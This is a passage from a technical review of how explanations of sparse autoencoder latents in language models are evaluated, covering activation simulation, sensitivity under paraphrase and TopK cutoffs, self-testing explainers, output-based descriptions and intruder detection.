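If "the word *stop*" has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, the best prediction for every "stop" is a tenth of the true strength, which accounts for only 10% of the squared activation. An explanation with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% also accounts for only 10%. The patterns in the worked example, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%, would account for 68%. Latents that fire more often contribute more to the total, so missing half of a common latent's firings leaves more of that total unexplained than missing half of a rare one's. The model's loss doesn't follow this formula exactly, because some errors affect its predictions more than others.

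Larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test too. In the best case, GPT-2 Small running on N2G predictions beat a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. Gao and colleagues note that the patterns still did not explain most of what the SAE reconstructs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried the same idea with English explanations in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token. Given an explanation and a text, Llama 3 8B predicted how strongly the latent would fire on the last token. When these predictions replaced the activations of all latents, the loss of the language model, Pythia 160M, was statistically similar to its loss with the transcoder's output set to zero. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results.

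The explanations produced too many false positives. Their predictions had an average true-negative rate of about 80%, so for a typical token they wrongly predicted that about 6,500 latents would fire and correctly predicted at most 32. A rate of 99% would still give about 330 false positives per token. For half of the predicted firings to be correct, the rate would have to be at least 99.9%.

Paulo and Belrose reduced the false positives by adjusting each latent's predictions to match how often and how strongly it actually fires. This set many wrong predictions to zero, but also many correct ones. Without the adjustment, the explanations were too imprecise to simulate even a fifth of the latents while preserving the model's performance. Some of the errors may come from Llama rather than the explanations, since it is a small model and a stronger one might apply the same explanations more accurately.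 Paulo and Belrose suggest making explanations more specific by contrasting very similar latents.

This test is hard to repeat on large dictionaries because it requires so many predictions. Predicting every latent on 10,000 texts took 327 million predictions, and with 16.8 million latents it would take 168 billion. In a later paper, Paulo and Belrose described the experiment's results as mostly negative.

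According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, without using latents. The descriptions were informative for three Claude models, but they also contained false claims about the input text, and further training did not make these less frequent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true. Reconstruction is also an easier test in one respect than Paulo and Belrose's, because the model that writes the description has seen the activation it describes. In their experiment, a fixed explanation had to predict activations on new text, so an overly broad one produced false positives.

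## Whether a latent fires on all the text it seems to describe

A false positive can mean that the latent fails to fire on some text that belongs to its concept, rather than that the explanation is wrong. Suppose two SAEs each have a latent that seems to represent harmful requests. The first latent fires on all 1,000 harmful requests in a corpus, and the second fires on an arbitrary 200 of them. Every activating example is a harmful request, so 40 examples from either latent would give a reader the same impression. More examples wouldn't reveal the 800 requests that the second latent misses, because they only include text on which the latent fired.

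To find such misses, one has to collect texts on which the latent ought to fire without first checking whether it does.

### Searching a corpus for a concept

In a July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for such texts in a natural corpus. For each of four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had assigned to latents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets from 0 (irrelevant) to 10. They then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the snippets that Claude rated highly. With this method, Claude only has to recognise the concept, rather than imagine all the ways it might come up.

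The latents mostly did not fire. The brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage Claude rated 10, about axons that fail to grow through scar tissue. The tourist attractions latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat rated 9. Other latents in the dictionary fired more often on these concepts but didn't always match them better. The latent that fired on the most brain-science snippets seems to respond to experimental methods in studies of human subjects, whether or not the study clearly involves the brain.

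This kind of search works poorly for rare concepts. It found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for that concept. It also scales poorly, since a million latents with a concept each would need 160 billion ratings. The result depends on the label, which may be broader than what the latent represents.

### Writing texts from an explanation

Researchers can have a language model write examples of a rare concept instead of searching for them. EleutherAI gave a model an explanation of a latent, asked for ten texts that should activate it, and counted how many did. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations from a GPT-2 SAE with 131,000 latents, and many failed to produce activating text. The explanations may have omitted essential context, or the model may have written poor examples.

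Texts that a model writes to test an explanation can also be too typical. Given the explanation "the word *stop*", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop". That would leave "won't stop" untested and hide that the explanation is too broad.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined written texts with natural ones. Their clarity score, like the one in *Semantic Regexes*, compares a latent's activations on texts written from the explanation with those on random text. Their responsiveness score uses natural snippets with a range of activations, and measures how well the activations separate those that express the concept from those that don't. Both scores are 0 at chance and 1 at best. They compared two Gemma Scope SAEs, using their own explanations and those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents:

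| Explanations | Width | Clarity | Responsiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Clarity is lower for the wider SAE, but this doesn't show that its latents are worse, because clarity also depends on which explanations are used. At a width of 16,000, switching from one set of explanations to the other changes clarity by 0.14, about as much as quadrupling the width does.

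One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was only "belt". A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the latent, so the latent gets a low clarity score even if it fires on every instance of the expression. Puri and colleagues found a group of latents like this, with low clarity but moderate to high scores on natural text. They suspect that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely and that the finer concepts are hard for the explainer to put into words.

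### Writing texts from the examples alone

Tian and colleagues avoid this confusion by leaving out the explanation. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Search 2 million tokens for text on which the latent fires, and keep 15 snippets, each with ten tokens on either side of the firing token. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five are a random sample that favours higher activations.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini with the firing tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that the examples vary.
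3. Run ten of the new texts through the language model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

In preliminary experiments they also added an automatically written explanation to the examples in the prompt. The new texts the model wrote then activated the latent less often than when the prompt had only the examples, apparently because some explanations were too general.

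The method works only if the new texts resemble the examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 genuine activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, whereas they rated all 16 texts written for some other latent as unrelated or weakly related.

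Given these numbers, bad writing is unlikely to cause most of the failures, but the samples are small. The difference of four percentage points has a standard error of about nine, so the generated texts could be noticeably worse than the real ones. About 30% of the generated texts also mention the concept too early, with five or fewer tokens before the one that should activate the latent. These texts fail more often, which makes some latents look less sensitive than they are.

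Tian and colleagues first studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107. Most latents had high sensitivity, but a good score on the usual explainer-and-scorer test did not guarantee it. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on that test, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one latent. Still, if every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.87 and the texts were independent, only about seven of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer by chance.

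They then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Mean sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at a width of one million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Latents in wider SAEs fire less often, but the decline remained after they reweighted the latents to give every SAE the same distribution of firing frequencies. At any given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly more sensitive latents.

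Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE tested from a benchmark collection for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of about 80. One of these was the Matryoshka SAE, which is meant to prevent absorption, so either it prevents absorption only partly or absorption is not the only cause of the decline.

The averages cover only latents that had at least 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of their shortened snippets, which excluded between half and four-fifths of the latents in Gemma Scope. They can still be usefully compared with the low clarity scores. If an explanation captured exactly what a latent's examples have in common, its precision on texts like these would equal the latent's sensitivity, which averaged about 0.93 at a width of 65,000. The explanations by Puri and colleagues had a clarity of 0.46. The two studies used different layers and selected latents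 differently, but the gap is so large that imprecise explanations probably account for much of it.

### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

One can also start from a text on which a latent fires and change only the wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o paraphrase texts and reviewed the results by hand to make sure that the meaning was the same. (This is Zhenting Huang; Jing Huang led the 2023 work on explanation precision and recall.) If $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, they define the sensitivity of latent $j$ as

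$$S_j = P\big(j \text{ fires on } x' \mid j \text{ fires on } x\big).$$

They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, three times each. For latents that they class as rare, the mean sensitivities were:

| Setting | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---:|
| $k = 32$, all widths | 0.645 |
| $k = 64$, all widths | 0.591 |
| $k = 128$, all widths | 0.497 |
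| Width 3,072, all $k$ | 0.575 |
| Width 6,144, all $k$ | 0.589 |
| Width 12,288, all $k$ | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while mean sensitivity differed by only about 1.9 points across the three widths. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction would have favored the ones with the least sensitive latents.

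Huang and colleagues explain the losses by the way TopK selects latents. Let $a_j(x)$ be latent $j$'s score before selection and $a_{(k+1)}(x)$ the highest score that TopK rejects. The latent's margin is

$$m_j(x) = a_j(x) - a_{(k+1)}(x).$$

TopK stops selecting a latent if a paraphrase reduces the latent's margin by more than $m_j(x)$, even if the latent's score hardly changes. One sentence in their data says that the band BIGBANG "transcends language", and its paraphrase uses "surpasses language barriers" instead. One latent ranked last of the 128 that TopK selected on the original, with a margin of 0.022. It ranked 155th on the paraphrase, so TopK did not select it.

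Margins predict the losses well. Among the eighth of active cases with the smallest margins, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those with the largest. A higher $k$ also puts the cutoff where scores are closer together. The last selected and first rejected scores were within 0.01 of each other for 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and 54% at $k = 128$.

The effect of $k$ at a given width is less clear. The paper gives a mean sensitivity of 0.585 for the SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$. If that figure belonged in the grid, the SAEs of the same width with lower $k$ would have to average about 0.56, so raising $k$ would not have lowered sensitivity. In another comparison, the same SAE has a sensitivity of 0.454, which would fit the overall decline.

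### Training latents to survive a paraphrase

If latents drop out because others overtake them, training could try to preserve their order. Huang and colleagues add a penalty for every latent $j$ in the set $S(x)$ of latents that fire on the original text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{j \in S(x)}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_j(x') - B(x'))\big)\Big]$$

Here $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, weighted towards the highest. The penalty is zero if the latent's score exceeds this average by at least $\gamma = 0.01$.

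On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the method or its settings, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff on every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive.

Part of the improvement may come from latents that fire more readily on any text. In a separate comparison, the share of rare latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. However, another audit in the paper found few false positives on unrelated text. The gain was also much smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.7 points, and Gemma-2-9B had a loss of 0.8 points.

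### Does width or L0 do the damage?

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as width increases and rises as L0 increases. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as $k$ increases and that width has little effect on it.

The studies disagree less about width than they seem to. When Huang and colleagues kept $k$ at 64 on Gemma-2-9B and increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647, or 2.5 points for a fourfold increase. Tian and colleagues measured a decline of about 3.5 points per fourfold increase between 65,000 and a million latents. The flat result comes only from GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of at most 12,288 latents, so width may matter more in larger models or dictionaries.

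The results for L0 point in opposite directions, and the type of SAE may not explain the difference. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own fixed threshold, so a latent can't drop out because others overtake it. But the benchmark SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested included TopK, and there too sensitivity generally rose with L0, although the results were noisy. How far a latent's activation is above the threshold also matters under JumpReLU. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Huang and colleagues found that latents stopped firing after paraphrasing in 62% of the active cases closest to the threshold, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it.

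The choice of test texts seems a more promising explanation. Tian and colleagues start mainly from a latent's strongest examples, whereas Huang and colleagues count any text on which it fires, however weakly. Raising L0 effectively lowers the cutoff, which can affect the two measures differently. As an invented example, suppose a latent scores 10 on 20 texts, 4 on another 20 and 1 on another 160. Suppose also that paraphrasing a text is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 2, and that 90% of the texts a model writes to resemble the strongest examples score 8 and the other 10% score 2.

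| | Cutoff at 3 | Cutoff at 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original texts on which the latent fires | 40 | 200 |
| Share of these on which it still fires after paraphrasing | 75% | 60% |
| Share of texts resembling the strongest examples on which it fires | 90% | 100% |

With the lower cutoff, the latent fires on every text that resembles its strongest examples. It also fires weakly on 160 more texts, and it stops firing on half of them when the wording changes. Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured.

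Results on artificial data fit this account. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations generated from 16,384 known features. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, latents fired in more of the cases where their best-matching feature was present, but also in more of the cases where it was absent. Like the test by Tian and colleagues, this measures whether a latent fires when its concept is present, rather than whether a given firing survives a change of wording.

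The studies also cover different latents. Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. In their GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, 2,599 of the 11,892 latents that ever fired were in this range. About 8,800 fired less often and did not count towards the averages. In the Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, the average latent fires on about 0.01% of tokens, a fiftieth of Huang and colleagues' lower limit. Whether the average latent in their own SAEs counts as rare depends on the width and $k$. It fires on 4.2% of tokens at a width of 3,072 with $k = 128$, which is within the range, but on only 0.26% at a width of 12,288 with $k = 32$, which is below it. Some of the apparent effect of $k$ could therefore come from comparing different kinds of latents.

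Huang and colleagues also gave the SAE the mean activations of up to 64 tokens, although they had trained it on single tokens. The rare latents that were active on an original text fired on 45% of unrelated paraphrases, far more than expected of latents that fire on at most 5% of inputs. Latents may behave differently on averages, in which case the sensitivities are weak evidence of how latents respond to single tokens.

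An experiment could settle the question by training TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations from one model, varying width from 16,000 to a million and L0 from 20 to 200 independently. It would compare latents with similar firing frequencies, token by token, on paraphrases of randomly chosen activating texts and on texts written to resemble the strongest examples. If a higher L0 reduced sensitivity only on the paraphrases, in both types of SAE, the choice of texts would explain the conflict. If it reduced sensitivity on both kinds of text in TopK SAEs but not in JumpReLU SAEs, competition at the cutoff would be the better explanation. The experiment should also count firings on unrelated text, since a latent that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity. A smaller version could use the artificial data, where misses can be identified with certainty, but it would need to vary the width,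 which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept fixed.

### A gap or a narrower concept

A latent that misses text may be defective, or it may represent something narrower than its readers think. Narrowness explains some of the misses that Turner and colleagues found. When the brain-science latent was inactive, other related latents often fired, including one that responds near the word "brain". Several latents may therefore each cover part of the topic, so low sensitivity in one of them is weak evidence about how well the SAE represents the whole topic. But Turner and colleagues could not explain every clear instance the latent missed in this way, and they suggest that the dictionary may lack some of what the model represents.

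Some of the latents that stop firing after paraphrasing are probably also working correctly. A latent for the word "transcends" should stop firing when the text says "surpasses" instead, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may encode wording.

Other losses are harder to justify. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and found that adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. A latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them, but a latent for shovels should still fire on "yellow shovel".

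Bolik and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active on the same phrase at an earlier layer. Among lost latents with this earlier activity, about 80% had encoder values close to zero on the noun, and few had clearly negative values. This looks more like a weak signal falling below a threshold than a concept that no longer applies. The pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

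SAEs also make mistakes when there is no hidden narrower concept to find. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, every feature is a known direction, yet the best SAEs detected features with an average F1 score of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the latents didn't use.

It is harder to say which explanation applies to the 82 insensitive latents that Tian and colleagues found. People could rarely tell the missed texts from the real examples, which suggests a gap, but a latent might also follow a distinction that people overlook, such as how the text divides into tokens. Telling these apart would require checking whether the misses follow a rule and whether the model still represents the concept in the missed texts. Chanin and colleagues did the second check for "short",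 using a probe to show that the model still represented its first letter, but Tian and colleagues did not do this for their 82 latents.

If a latent doesn't fire on some of the text that fits its label, the label is too broad for someone who only wants to know where the latent fires. A better explanation can state the narrower rule, if there is one. If the misses follow no rule, rewording won't help, and the most one can do is report how often the latent fires on text that fits the label.

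## Explainers that test their own guesses, and descriptions by effect

To find the narrower rule behind a label that is too broad, an explainer needs text that fits the label but does not activate the latent. This text can come from a corpus, or the explainer can write it and check whether the latent activates.

### Adding inactive text to the prompt

The simplest approach is to change the prompt. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a language model ten random phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't, and asked it to label what the activating phrases have in common. They used an SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama 3.3 70B. The labels served to compare datasets, so their results don't measure the labels' precision.

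Random snippets rarely help here, for the same reason they rarely help in scoring. For the "don't stop" latent, the chance that at least one of ten random inactive snippets contains "stop" is only about 3%. Near misses from neighbouring latents would be more useful. Delisle and Tan used them for scoring, but their explainers saw only activating text, so their results don't show how much near misses would have improved the explanations.

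Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 snippets, and adding ten near misses would raise the cost by at most a quarter, from $200 to $250 per million latents. But near misses found this way cover only distinctions that the dictionary already makes. If no neighbouring latent fires on "bus stop", the near misses won't include that phrase.

### Proposing, testing and revising

An explainer that writes its own test sentences doesn't have this limitation. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, have GPT-5 run experiments on a latent:

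1. GPT-5 reads the latent's ten strongest examples and proposes several explanations. At least one must concern text that should not activate the latent.
2. It writes a test sentence for each explanation. A program runs the sentence through the language model and the SAE and returns the latent's activation.
3. GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another sentence.
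4. When it has accepted or rejected every explanation, or reaches the maximum number of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a final description.

For one latent in Qwen3-4B, the explanation on Neuronpedia was "English negative contractions using *n't*". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate the latent, and the final description covered only "can't".

The table shows how two rounds of revision might go for such a latent. Apart from the zeros for "won't" and "don't", the numbers are invented. The corpus has 1,000 contractions with "n't", including 120 instances of "can't". It also has 80 other expressions of inability, such as "cannot".

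| Explanation | Test sentences, with activations | Texts that fit | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Negative contractions with "n't" | "She can't swim" (6), "He won't answer" (0), "They don't mind" (0) | 1,000 | 12% |
| Words for being unable to do something | "She cannot swim" (0), "He was unable to answer" (0) | 200 | 60% |
| The contraction "can't" | "You can't park here" (6), the same with a curly apostrophe (6) | 120 | 100% |

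Recall is 100% in every row, so only precision improves.

Han and colleagues tested 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B, and compared the results with one-pass explanations, also by GPT-5. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the latent above half its highest known value. Averaged over the 12 layers, it rose from 0.30 with one-pass explanations to 0.59 with the explainer that tests its guesses. The correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out examples rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

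Neither measure is precision on natural text. Generative accuracy comes close, but a language model writes the test sentences and may include only typical cases. The measure also doesn't penalise explanations that are too narrow, so one that only quoted the latent's strongest example would probably score near 1.

The tests can still uncover rules that would be very hard to guess from examples. Part of the final description of another Qwen3-4B latent covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster", although all five contain "mst". However, GPT-5 can only exclude words that it tests.

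### Training an explainer on activations

Testing every latent separately takes a lot of compute, so one might instead train an explainer on the results of such tests. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAEExplainer*, using an instruction-tuned version of the model under study as the explainer. They put a placeholder token in its prompt and add the latent's decoder direction to the explainer's activations at that token, instead of showing it examples.

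They first train the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations for 10,000 to 40,000 latents. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of 5,000 to 10,000 other latents, and another model writes four texts, $T(e)$, for each candidate $e$. The candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of these texts:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a_t$$

They pair the best candidate explanation with another that scores at least 15% lower, if there is one. They then train the explainer on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce the better explanation in each pair. They repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

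For example, after the initial training, the explanation of one Llama-3.1-8B latent was "references to naval ships and their specifications", which had a generative accuracy of 0. After one round, the explanation was about shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates, and its accuracy was 0.8. The second round narrowed it to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and raised its accuracy to 1.

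He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new latents from each of two layers in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its generative accuracy averaged 49%, compared with 43% for one-pass explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% for those by GPT-5 and 27% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, which were the explainer's initial training data.

The reward penalises broad explanations less than these results might suggest. If 12% of the texts written for "negative contractions with *n't*" contain "can't", there is a 40% chance that at least one of the four texts does, and the explanation may then score as high as the correct one. The reward also doesn't penalise overly narrow explanations. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates, generative accuracy rose but the explanations described the latents' effects on output less well, perhaps because the selected explanations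 had become narrower. Training also leaves out latents for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, and these may well include many of the narrowest latents.

A small test with people gives better evidence about precision. Three annotators read explanations of 50 latents and chose which of two similar texts activated each one. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 latents with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25. The test is still balanced, with one activating text in each pair, so it doesn't measure precision in natural text.

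Broad explanations can also make unrelated latents look alike. He and colleagues took 2,000 latents and selected the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least similar. For 15.9% of these pairs, Neuronpedia's default explanations were among the most similar 10% of explanation pairs, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer. The figure would be 10% if the similarity of explanations were unrelated to the similarity of directions. In one such pair, a latent for HTML and CSS and a latent for filling and migrating databases both had default labels beginning "Technical terms related to". This check requires no test texts, but explanations can be distinct and still wrong.

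In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also generate explanations from decoder directions, but without activation feedback. They trained Gemma 3 models on Neuronpedia explanations of latents from 262,000-latent SAEs. In the best setting, the generated explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of test latents drawn from the whole dictionary and 80.5% of those near its beginning, where Matryoshka training tends to put general latents. Narrower latents may therefore be harder to explain from their directions. But they measured only agreement, so repeating an overly broad Neuronpedia explanation would count as a success.

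### Describing a latent by its output

For some latents, the effect on the model's output is easier to describe than the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but the text before them has no simple description. The explanation based on its activating text scored only 0.6 on detection.

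To score descriptions of such effects, they cut each prompt at the first token on which the latent fires. The model then continues the prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent's activation increased. A second model estimates the probability of the description $z$ given each continuation, and the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p(z \mid g)\Big],$$

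where $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of normal continuations and $G_I(x)$ that of continuations with the intervention. If the log-probability of "reputation" is −9 after a normal continuation and −6 after one with the intervention, that pair contributes 3 to the average.

A strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word, which would be trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions that change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They found a slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores, so latents that are hard to describe by their inputs are, if anything, slightly easier to describe by their effects.

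Their procedure still needs text on which the latent fires, and they excluded latents that fired on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with an L0 of 32, that cutoff would exclude a latent that fires at the average rate.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two methods that need no activating text. One amplifies the latent on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. The other converts the decoder direction $v$ directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

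$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. An explainer then writes a description from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

A description of a latent's effects can narrow a description based on its inputs. For example, one latent fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that the latent represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which appear in far fewer texts than business competition does.

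More often, though, the output description alone is a poor guide to when the latent fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model write five sentences that fit a description and five unrelated ones. A description passes if the latent's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit, so firing on just one of them can be enough. For SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, descriptions from the strongest examples passed 44% of the time, those from vocabulary scores 24%, and those based on both 60%. In a separate test, a judge used the description to pick which of three sets of texts came from amplifying the latent. Descriptions from vocabulary scores beat those from examples (56.5% to 49.2%) on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, but not on GPT-2's.

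They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma Scope latents. For 23% of them, the output description was a more general version of the input description, so it would tend to have lower precision if used to predict when the latent fires.

The encoder determines when a latent fires, while the decoder direction determines its effect. For example, if the "war" latent split into separate latents for trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars, all three might promote the same word. "Promotes *war*" would correctly describe each one's effect but wouldn't help anyone predict which of them fires on a given text.

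Output descriptions can nevertheless help find activating text for latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for latents in Gemma-2-2B with no known activating examples. The prompts activated 62% of these latents in the residual stream and 9% in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Such a prompt shows that a latent can fire, but not what it usually responds to in natural text.

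### How many output tokens a latent affects

Gao and colleagues measure how concentrated a latent's effects are without describing them. They set one latent to zero at a given token and record how the scores of all $V$ vocabulary tokens change at that position and later ones, $T = 16$ positions in all. After subtracting the median change at each position, they have a vector $\delta$ with $VT$ entries and calculate

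$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2.$$

If the ablation changes $m$ entries by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, the squared ratio equals $m$, so the result is the effective share of scores affected.

For latents in GPT-2 Small, this share was 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for individual entries of the residual stream. Since 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens per position, a short list of promoted words can leave out much of a latent's effect. Effects became more concentrated as $k$ increased, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$. Higher $k$ also made latents harder to explain with token patterns, so the SAEs with the most concentrated effects aren't the ones whose latent firings are easiest to predict.

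### What this costs for millions of latents

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn when it starts with ten candidate explanations. Paulo and colleagues' estimates for Llama 70B imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that price, running one turn for each of a million latents would cost about $9,000, or 45 times as much as explaining them in one pass. Running five turns for each of 16.8 million latents would cost about $760,000.

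Training an explainer spreads the computing time over all the latents in the dictionary. For the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues' full procedure takes roughly 9 to 11 hours on one A100 graphics card for each SAE. Explaining another latent then takes only a short prompt, but nobody has tested whether that explanation activates the latent. Testing six candidate explanations for each of a million latents at the speed of their training procedure would take about 300 to 800 hours.

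Output descriptions don't require a search for examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that calculating vocabulary scores for all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B takes about 140 times less computation than running the model on 3.2 million tokens to collect examples. An explainer still has to write each description.

Most uses of an SAE don't require a carefully tested explanation of every latent. When Jiang and colleagues compared the outputs of different models, they relabelled only the 200 latents whose frequencies differed most. Ten turns of SAGE for each of these would cost about $18 at the Llama price.

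## Judging latents without a written explanation

A written explanation can get a low score because the latent makes no sense to people, or only because the explainer described it badly. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring sensitivity from examples alone, and interpretability can be judged in a similar way. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if people can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, so nobody has to put the pattern into words.

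### Finding the intruder

Their main test, intruder detection, adapts an older test for topic models in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong to a topic.

1. Sort the texts that activate a latent by activation strength, divide them into deciles, and sample four 32-token texts from one decile.
2. Add an intruder, a text on which this latent doesn't fire but some other latent does.
3. Mark the firing tokens in the four activating texts, and about as many randomly chosen tokens in the intruder.
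4. Ask a person or a language model which of the five texts is the intruder.

The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over deciles. Guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, using TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents and $k = 32$ from four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported an accuracy of 65% on 56 latents, and 78% for texts from the top decile. The version published at ICLR 2026 covers 105 latents, with similar accuracies of 64% and 78%. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

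Most of these latents therefore follow a pattern that a person can pick up from four examples, although two interpretability researchers may be better at this than most people. Each latent's score is rough because it rests on 10 to 20 answers, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points at an accuracy of 64%.

Language models can largely replace the human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human scores (0.85 in the first version). On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. People mostly found the latents easier than Claude did, so Claude's scores don't seem to depend on patterns too convoluted for people to see. The judge has to be fairly capable, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

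### Intruders from another decile

Sampling by decile shows that a latent's strong activations are clearer than its weak ones. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which the latent fires on all five texts, but the intruder comes from a different decile. If a latent represents a single concept that is either present or absent, its strong and weak activations should look alike, and accuracy should be about 20%. If it represents something that comes in degrees, accuracy should rise with the distance between the deciles. Accuracy should also be the same whether a weak example is hidden among strong ones or a strong one among weak ones.

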